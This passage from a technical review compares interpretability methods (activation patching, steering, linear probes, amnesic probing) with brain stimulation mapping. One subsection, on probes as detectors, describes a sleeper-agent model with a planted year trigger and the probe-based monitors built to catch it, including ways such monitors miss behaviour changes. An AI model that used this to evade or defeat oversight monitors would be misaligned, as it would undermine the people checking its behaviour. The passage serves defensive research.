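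Patching at different depths can also show where in the network a signal takes effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes, then patched between an image with two shapes and the same image with one removed. In the early layers, inserting the missing shape's activations changed the count from one to two. In the middle layers, patching a shape present in both images was enough to change the count to the other image's. In the final layers, the count changed only when the researchers patched the summary token, whose activations the model uses to classify the whole image. Each result also held in reverse, from two to one.

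Large models have too many connections for researchers to patch each one separately. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the activation:

estimated effect = (*h* in the clean run − *h* in the corrupted run) × gradient of *M* with respect to *h*

For an activation with many numbers, researchers add up the products. According to Barez and colleagues, this method scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass to calculate the gradients, whereas path patching needs a separate run for each connection.

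The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with *h*. If the output were *h*² and *h* rose from 0 to 2, the estimate from the gradient at 0 would be zero, but the output would rise by 4. Researchers can check a high estimate by patching the component, but they may never check a component whose estimate was wrongly near zero.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction *v*, which has length 1, to an activation *h*:

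new activation = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*v*

Here ‖*h*‖ is the norm, or length, of the activation, and *c* sets the strength. If *c* is 0.1, the added vector is one-tenth as long as the activation. Scaling by the norm makes it easier to compare strengths across layers and models whose activations differ in size. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses another version, which adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, such as sentences about a king and sentences about a queen.

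If steering along a direction makes a model write "she" instead of "he", activating that direction was sufficient for the change, given the rest of the model's state during that run. As with a finger movement evoked by stimulating the motor cortex, this does not show that the direction is necessary when the model writes "she" without steering.

### Activations the model never produces by itself

Interventions can push activations into states that the model never reaches on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this for several common methods and cites patching experiments that multiplied values by up to 15.

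Even copying a natural value can create an unnatural combination. Suppose that two numbers in an activation always stay within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and that one input produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it makes no difference to the model's later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs do not use. A hidden pathway can produce the answer the researcher predicted, so that the experiment appears to confirm the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues add that whether a departure does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

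Liu and Chen tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. In four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, they planted pathways that were silent on all the test prompts, then switched them off to see which interventions had depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying successes that came through a planted pathway, with areas under the curve of 0.21 to 0.46.

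A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The check gave areas of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

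In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 percent of successes in one verb-agreement experiment, where the researchers deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. So unnatural activations are common, but there is less evidence that they often produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. The check would miss many cases where only the combination of neurons is unusual. All four models are also small by current standards.

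Electrical stimulation has the same flaw, and it is probably worse. A train of 50 pulses per second makes neurons fire in combinations that the brain is unlikely to produce by itself, and clinicians cannot substitute a natural pattern from another input.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in language models and found that another layer could compensate within the same run. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and could be expected to encourage backups.

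Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that later components in that study made up for about 70 percent of an ablated head's effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit of the correct word, ablating it would cause later components to add about 1.4, so the logit would fall by only about 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the output would underestimate the head's usual contribution by about 70 percent.

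*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after ablating individual heads in models of different sizes and families. The researchers compared the change in the logit with the change in the ablated head's direct contribution, and attributed the gap to self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since shown that a head that looks like a backup may not be one. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022, had identified four backup heads that behave like the main name-copying heads. Ablating the main heads should increase the effect of ablating a true backup, but for three of the four heads the effect barely changed. For another backup head, it rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected.

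The rest of the model can also exaggerate the effect of an ablation. In the same study, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads helped the model choose the correct name when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong one when the circuit was ablated, which accounts for part of the drop.

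For this reason, a single ablation is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the results hold for new examples. Few circuits are likely to pass every test. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour. Hanna and colleagues, however, describe circuits as necessary and sufficient, and generally no more than 5 percent of a model.

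Stimulation is flawed too, because it can miss a site whose function another area can take over. In a neural network, this compensation happens immediately because later layers compute with the altered inputs, whereas the monkeys in Jeurissen and colleagues' study recovered over a few hundred trials. Compensation is also easier to study in a network, because researchers can ablate two components together or hold later components at their normal values.

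### Trained directions that activate an unused pathway

A model may represent a property across many neurons, so researchers often patch one direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a direction by training it until patching along it changes the output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction can work without being one the model uses. Their example is a network with three hidden units, whose values for an input *x* are *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*. The output is

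output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*

No later part of the network uses *h*₁. *h*₂ is always 0, although changing it would affect the output. The signal travels through *h*₃. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run where the input was 5.

| Patch | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along *h*₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Along an equal mix of *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

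Patching along the mixed direction gives the same output as patching *h*₃. It does this by using the variation in *h*₁ to activate *h*₂, which no ordinary input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in a layer of neurons that contributes little to the name task. They tried to make the model favour the wrong name by patching between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. Patching the whole layer instead strengthened the preference for the correct name by 8 percent. Patching a trained direction in that layer weakened the preference by 46.7 percent, but only by 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output.

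In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this test can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, raising *h*₃ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even *h*₃ lies partly along a direction that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part and repeating the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80 percent of the effect. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the trained direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases.

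Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated both objections. They acknowledged that the labels in the small example are arbitrary, since a change of coordinates can make the mixed direction look like the genuine one. But in GPT-2, the same change would have to combine activations from different components. They also argued that several components usually contribute to the model's answer, so a component that shifts the model's preference by about half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

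The reply shows that failing the test does not prove that a direction is unused. It explains less well why one direction had a large effect when the whole layer had almost none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from this comparison. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that when an activation is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. For the GPT-2 result, this would mean that the rest of the layer moved the output in the opposite direction by about 55 percentage points.

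Researchers found that intervening on a trained direction often has a larger effect than replacing the entire input. In one small model given film reviews, intervening on a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When the researchers changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They repeated this comparison across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that a trained direction represents the concept.

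Liu and Chen also found that training can lead DAS to hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways of the more detectable kinds, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning about trained directions, but not their particular test. How often DAS finds such pathways in unmodified models remains uncertain.

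Brain stimulation shares only part of this flaw. Current can send activity along a connection that the task does not use. But clinicians do not train a pattern of current to produce the result they expect, so stimulation avoids the exaggeration that comes from training.

### Edits that work away from the located fact

Finding where a model uses a fact does not necessarily show where to change it. In *causal tracing*, an early form of patching, researchers add random noise to the model's input so that it no longer gives the correct answer, then restore activations from the run without noise to see which ones bring the correct answer back. Researchers have used this method to choose which weights to edit so that the model gives a different answer.

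*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing does not indicate which layer to edit, and suggested that an edit in one layer can override information in another. The tracing results were still useful because they drew attention to the activations at the last word of a fact's subject, and edits based on that word work better on average than edits based on other words.

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so an edit can also succeed by activating an unused pathway, even if the layer does not store the fact. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes where information takes effect during a run from its source in the weights. On this view, activation patching may identify a component that routes or combines information stored elsewhere.

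Clinicians cannot write a new fact into a patient's brain, so stimulation mapping has no counterpart to editing. But both methods can lead people to infer, mistakenly, that a behaviour depends on any place from which someone can change it. Otchy and colleagues' rats are a counterexample, because they kept their lever skill after losing the motor cortex.

### Interventions that remove too little or too much

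An intervention aimed at one property can leave some of it behind or disturb other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) introduced scores for both problems. *Completeness* measures how fully the target property changes, and *selectivity* measures how well other properties stay the same. Both range from 0 to 1, and the paper combines them as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

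Reliability is lower than the simple average of completeness and selectivity when an intervention does well on only one of them. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 would have a reliability of 0.45, compared with an average of 0.6.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may remove a property more completely but also cause more collateral damage. If the model's behaviour then changes, the researcher cannot tell whether the change came from removing the property or from the damage.

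Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, tried to improve both scores without training a probe. To change the subject of "The key … on the table" from singular to plural, their method follows the gradient that raises the logit of "are" and lowers that of "is". It had higher reliability than earlier methods on two sets of language tests, using models with 8 billion and 70 million parameters. However, the method chooses its direction by the effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest that such an effect may not show what the model normally uses, so a high score is better evidence that the method can control the output than that it has found the model's usual mechanism.

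Barez and colleagues propose a *specificity* score for ablations, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on all the behaviours tested, ignoring the sign of each effect. If an ablation lowered performance by 6 points on the target task and by 2 points on each of two other tasks, its specificity would be 6 / 10, or 0.6. An ablation can score high because the researcher did not test the other behaviours it impairs.

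Stimulation requires the same compromise over how much current to use, and its results also depend on the examiner's choice of tasks. Clinicians have fewer ways to assess either problem because they cannot measure how much of a site's normal activity the current has replaced.

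## Probes checked by intervention in the same model

Some researchers have trained probes and intervened on the same model, much as clinicians record and stimulate in the same patient. The two results can be compared more directly in a model than in a patient, because the probe and the intervention can use the same activations on the same inputs.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples and saves its activations at one layer. For a property with two values, such as whether a word is a noun, a *linear probe* computes

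score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the activation, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight and adding the results. If *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A standard formula turns this score into a probability, here about 82 percent. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples.

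The weights also define a direction in the model's activations, which a researcher can then ablate or steer along.

If one label is far more common than the others, a probe can reach high accuracy by always predicting it. A probe can also score well by detecting a property that merely accompanies the target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, trained probes to distinguish navigation problems from logic problems in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The probes were 100 percent accurate at all 32 layers. This reveals little about how the model handles space, because the navigation problems contain words such as "left" and "forward", while the logic problems contain words such as "True" and "and". In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, even probes limited to a single random direction averaged 82.5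 percent accuracy.

A flexible probe may also learn the task on its own. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, whether or not the model has done any of the computation the task requires.

### What control tasks rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes had to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculated

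selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorised the random labels much better. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably make it more selective.

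Two of ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify, rather than because it represents grammar better.

A probe's score on random labels depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts was right on 74.5 percent of random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. An activation that clearly identifies each word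 makes those labels easier to memorise.

A control task also tests only for the shortcut its designers had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with real labels than with shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in area under the curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

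None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. A probe on the unused unit B in the toy system could pass them all.

### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by erasing a property and checking whether the model got worse at its task. Erasing one direction *w* from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along it:

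new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

In the example above, *h* · *w* and ‖*w*‖² both equal 2.5, so the new activation is (2, −1) − (1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, −1.5). Its dot product with *w* is 0. The probe gives every erased activation the same score, *b*, so it can no longer tell examples apart.

After one probe's direction is erased, a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and erasing their directions until no linear probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to the internal state of BERT, a language model from 2018, just before it predicts each word. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

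BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly before any erasure. The last two columns show its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions erased | Random directions erased | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
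| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries well above chance, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. The best evidence that BERT uses a property is for part of speech, since erasing it did far more damage than erasing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing any 738 ruins most predictions.

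Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 percent. Erasing grammatical relations had evidently removed other information too.

"Amnesic Probing" concludes that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the model. That conclusion depends on how the probes are scored. Type of name has the highest probe accuracy of the six properties, but mostly because one label covers 86 percent of words. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the accuracy the model loses when the property is removed is about 0.77. This is not good evidence for a strong link either, because there are only six properties, and removing those with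 more labels generally also meant removing more directions.

The result for phrase boundaries also has limits. In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting, which makes the task easy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2 percent. Erasing random directions instead left it at 57.5 and 57.3 percent, respectively. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which erasing them at the end cannot reveal. Barez and colleagues add that redundant copies of the information could preserve performance.

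### Probing and patching a model that counts

Huang and Chang compared probes with patching at every layer of their shape-counting model. The model divides an image into squares and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each square, plus the summary token. The researchers trained probes to read the total number of shapes (1 to 10) from a single token.

| Layers | Probe on a shape's token | Patching a shape's token | Probe on the summary token | Patching the summary token |
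|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | low accuracy | changes the count if it adds or removes a shape | low accuracy | no change |
| Middle | limited but rising accuracy | changes the count even if the shape is in both images | about 90% | no change |
| Final | above 90% | no change | about 90% or more | changes the count |

Someone who relied on probes would look for the count in the shapes' tokens at the final layers, where patching has no effect, and would probably overlook the same tokens in the middle layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the shapes to the summary token. Patching the summary token at that stage has no effect because later layers overwrite it.

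The answer comes from the summary token alone, so a shape's token can affect it only if a later layer copies information from that token to the summary token. No layers remain after the last one, so the shape tokens are inert there even if a probe can read them well.

In the middle layers, the probe had to predict the exact count, while the patch only had to change the model's answer from one to two or back. A token could carry a signal that is too rough for the probe but enough for the patch to work. The patches between images with more shapes support this. Copying a rectangle's token from an image with three shapes into an image containing only the rectangle raised the model's count to two, but never to three. The probe's low accuracy may therefore correctly reflect how imprecise the information is, even though the model uses it.

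Huang and Chang confirmed that decoding and influence can peak at different layers, but they tested only 20 pairs of images in one 12-layer model trained on synthetic pictures. Their result doesn't show how often this happens in other models.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe separated true from false statements with an area under the curve of 0.98.

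They used a *sparse autoencoder* to break the probe's direction into parts. This second network learned to rebuild each activation as a sum of a small number of *features*, chosen from 16,384 learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights, then ranked them separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each one.

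The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would produce fewer than one.

The researchers then removed features from the model's activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 such features changed 27 percent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. Because the researchers had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answers, they repeated the test on statements not used in the selection. The gap was smaller there, with 12.2 percent of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe-only ones.

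A further comparison used five random samples of 600 statements.

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features with large contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

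The probe's direction did influence the model, although the paper's title suggests a failure of probing. The probe's weights alone were not enough to find the influential features. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe changes little if the feature is hardly ever active. Taking activity into account solved most of the problem, as the second row shows. The sensitivity ranking, which did not use the probe, was no better than ranking by alignment.

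The share of answers that changed rose to 31 percent with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10 percent with all 126 removed, because the last ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Removing features did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

Probe weights can also depend heavily on the training settings. Tiwari and colleagues trained another kind of probe on the same activations and varied a setting that penalises large weights. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the 30 most important features changed. At the strongest penalty, only 7 percent of all the features on the old and new lists appeared on both. Similarly accurate probes can thus suggest quite different explanations of the model. All these results come from one layer of one model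 and a single autoencoder, so the percentages may not hold for others.

### Similar probe scores, different effects of removal

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models trained on images use something they learned from images to solve text problems. They defined a *vision–language direction* as the average activation for text minus the average for images, and removed activity along it while the model worked on text alone.

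In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one early layer lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 points and raised it on logic problems by 5.6 points, a difference of 33.2 points. Removing random directions had no comparable effect. BAGEL has one pathway for interpreting images (the "understanding path") and another for generating them, and the researchers found a separate direction for each. Removing the generation direction lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. Removing the understanding direction did not hurt spatial problems more than logic problems.

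| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full activation: navigation or logic problem? | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Probe on the vision–language direction alone: same question | 100% | 73% |
| Probe on the full activation: does the route end ahead of or behind the start? | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Extra loss on spatial problems after removal | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

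The full activations were about equally informative in both models, including about where the route ended, which could be guessed correctly 67 percent of the time by always choosing the more common answer. But the directions the researchers removed were not equally informative. The comparison shows that probing the whole activation does little to predict the effect of removing one particular direction. It is weaker evidence that two equally readable directions can differ in their effects.

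The interventions differed too. In Chameleon, the researchers removed all the activity along the direction at one layer. In BAGEL, they removed 30 or 50 percent of it at each of seven layers, and neither strength selectively harmed performance on spatial problems. When they removed the 16 directions that captured most of the difference between text and images, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and by 32.3 points on logic problems. The understanding path therefore affects the model's performance, but they found no part of it that mainly affects spatial problems.

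Chameleon started at 42 percent on navigation problems, which ask whether a route returns to its starting point. Random guessing between yes and no would get about half right, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model answers rather than in how it follows the route.

Zhang and colleagues report the opposite mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B, but the two results come from different pairs of tasks. The vision–language direction had a very strong effect on behaviour in one pair, but it distinguished navigation from logic problems only 54 percent of the time. Removing the direction also hardly changed performance on navigation, so its poor accuracy there does not much contradict its strong effect elsewhere.

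They also report that the model Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 percent of navigation problems correctly, although a probe predicted the route's endpoint with 90 percent accuracy. They infer that Emu3 contains the information but does not use it. Yet the probe worked best at the embedding layer, the model's first layer, so it may have relied on simple cues in the wording, such as how often "forward" appears, rather than on a position that Emu3 had computed.

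### Steering along a probe's direction during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, and whether this changes as a model learns. Xun used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved during training, and tested eight saved copies of each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four kinds of task.

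From the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, a probe could identify the target almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of at least 0.990 at every model size. The models' own answers developed much later. In the largest model, the score for the correct answer was 0.524 at first, barely better than chance, and reached 0.909 only at the end of training.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations, measured the change in the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, and compared it with the change from adding random directions of equal length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the probe's direction had no more effect than random ones, with a cut-off of two standard deviations. Four of the other five results were harmful, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only helpful one was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared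 by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would cross this cut-off by chance.

The experiment followed a plan fixed in advance, and Xun reports its failures, including two main hypotheses about the timing of control that remained unresolved. A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. However, several features of the design limit what the null results can show.

The measurements were too noisy to detect small effects in the largest models. Random directions typically had an effect of 0.029 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 in the one with 12 billion. Both exceed 0.016, the largest effect of any probe direction in the study.

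In the largest model, typical activity along the probe's direction also grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical amount to less than half of it. Some of the early harm could come from pushing activations far outside their usual range. In the null cases, Xun tried several strengths and found little effect at any of them, so a weak push does not fully explain those results.

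Near-perfect decoding after 1,000 steps does not show that the model had formed a sophisticated representation, because each task contrasted a small set of answer formats and the probe may have needed only a simple difference in the prompts. Steering along the probe's direction was not reliably effective at any stage, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. The results show a gap between reading and steering, but they don't show that training eventually closes it.

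### Why a failed push does not show disuse

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) obtained three different results from interventions on the same model. They gave language models questions with premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises about 97 percent of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right about half the time.

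In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers then looked for the directions that best captured the difference between pairs of questions with opposite answers.

- **Changing the activity along the direction** had almost no effect. Accuracy moved by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- **Erasing it** removed 96 percent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in each pair. Erasing a random direction removed none.
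- **Replacing the whole activation** with one from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57 percent of the answers the model had got wrong.

Ding and Zhang's other two tests show that this direction affects the model's predictions and that the full activation contains enough to change an answer, although the first test alone might have led them to conclude that the model ignores the direction. But the other two tests do not prove that the model was using the correct answer all along. The researchers selected the direction because it captured how the paired questions differed, so erasing it would naturally make the two predictions more alike. A method designed to erase everything a linear probe could read about the answer removed only 22 percent of the difference. A whole activation from late in the model can also carry over another question's answer.

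A null result can also come from choosing the wrong direction. In Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first tried 19 combinations of layers and strengths and found no selective effect. They had estimated the vision–language direction without passing real images through the model. They then re-estimated it from real images and text, and removing this new direction lowered accuracy on navigation problems from 57.6 to 24.0 percent while leaving accuracy on logic problems almost unchanged.

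Even a well-chosen direction may steer one model and not another. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim et al., 2026) used probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story that a model was writing. The probes did better on Gemma (0.754) than on OLMo (0.701), compared with about 0.47 for a constant prediction. In OLMo, steering along a probe's direction raised the share of events that changed relationships between characters by 17 points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma, steering either way lowered the share and made much of the text incoherent. The Gemma test used only 30 stories per condition, and steering at a different layer or with a different method might have worked.

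A failed steering attempt is even weaker evidence that a model doesn't use information than a negative result in stimulation mapping, because steering only adds activity. A model could depend on the information along a direction and still respond weakly to more of it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would need to erase it thoroughly, ideally at several layers, and check that the erasure had worked.

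### Probes as detectors

A probe can be useful even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. A monitor that warns of dangerous behaviour, for example, needs only a signal that reliably accompanies that behaviour. Xun argues for using probes in this way, although they worked badly for changing the model's behaviour in the same study.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 example involving a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a sign that the year is 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector from pairs of simple exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous and answered yes or no. These exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector identified triggered prompts with an area under the curve above 0.99.

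The researchers attribute this success to the trigger, which changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. A model that developed a harmful tendency without a deliberately planted trigger might not give such a clear signal.

As with recording maps, a detector with a high score can still produce many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million prompts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The detector could still be useful if a slower, more accurate check followed.

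Detectors also have to work on inputs unlike those used in training. Ding and Zhang trained their probe only on questions that agreed with common sense, and it remained about 97 percent accurate on questions that contradicted common sense. But Tiwari and colleagues cite 2026 work by Subramanyam Sahoo and colleagues, who found that accurate probes for a model's mode of reasoning were instead detecting the format of the task. Such a probe could fail when the format changed, and testing it on more examples in the old format would not reveal the problem.

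In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the shared features changed 13 percent of answers but moved the truth probe's reading by only 5 percent. Removing the probe-only features changed 6 percent of answers and moved the reading by 24 percent. A monitor that relied on this reading could miss a real change in behaviour, or raise an alarm over a change with little effect. Knowing which features the model uses can therefore help even when the aim is only detection.

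### Probes as a first screen

Probes can also help researchers decide where to intervene. One run per example provides the activations for every layer, and training a linear probe on them takes little computing power, whereas intervention requires new runs for each layer. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses that interventions can then test, but not relying on probes alone to judge a model's safety.

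In Chameleon-7B, probes on the vision–language direction averaged 94 percent accuracy in the first seven layers, 98 percent in the next nine and 68 percent in the remaining sixteen. A researcher who used these scores as a screen and tested only the first sixteen layers would have halved the search and kept the layer where removal did the most damage. Probe accuracy alone could not have identified that layer, since many of its neighbours scored almost as well.

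In Huang and Chang's counting model, the same strategy would have discarded the middle-layer tokens that changed the answer. Researchers can estimate how often a screen wrongly discards components by also intervening on a random sample of the discarded ones, which requires only extra computation.

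## Brain-mapping methods tried on artificial systems

Neuroscientists can rarely verify a brain map, because nobody knows exactly how a brain produces speech or movement. Researchers can record from every part of an artificial system and disable any part, and for some systems they also know what each part does. Several groups have therefore tried brain-mapping methods on a microprocessor, small neural networks and language models.

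### Lesioning a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) up to the circuits that add numbers and store results. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They lesioned one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

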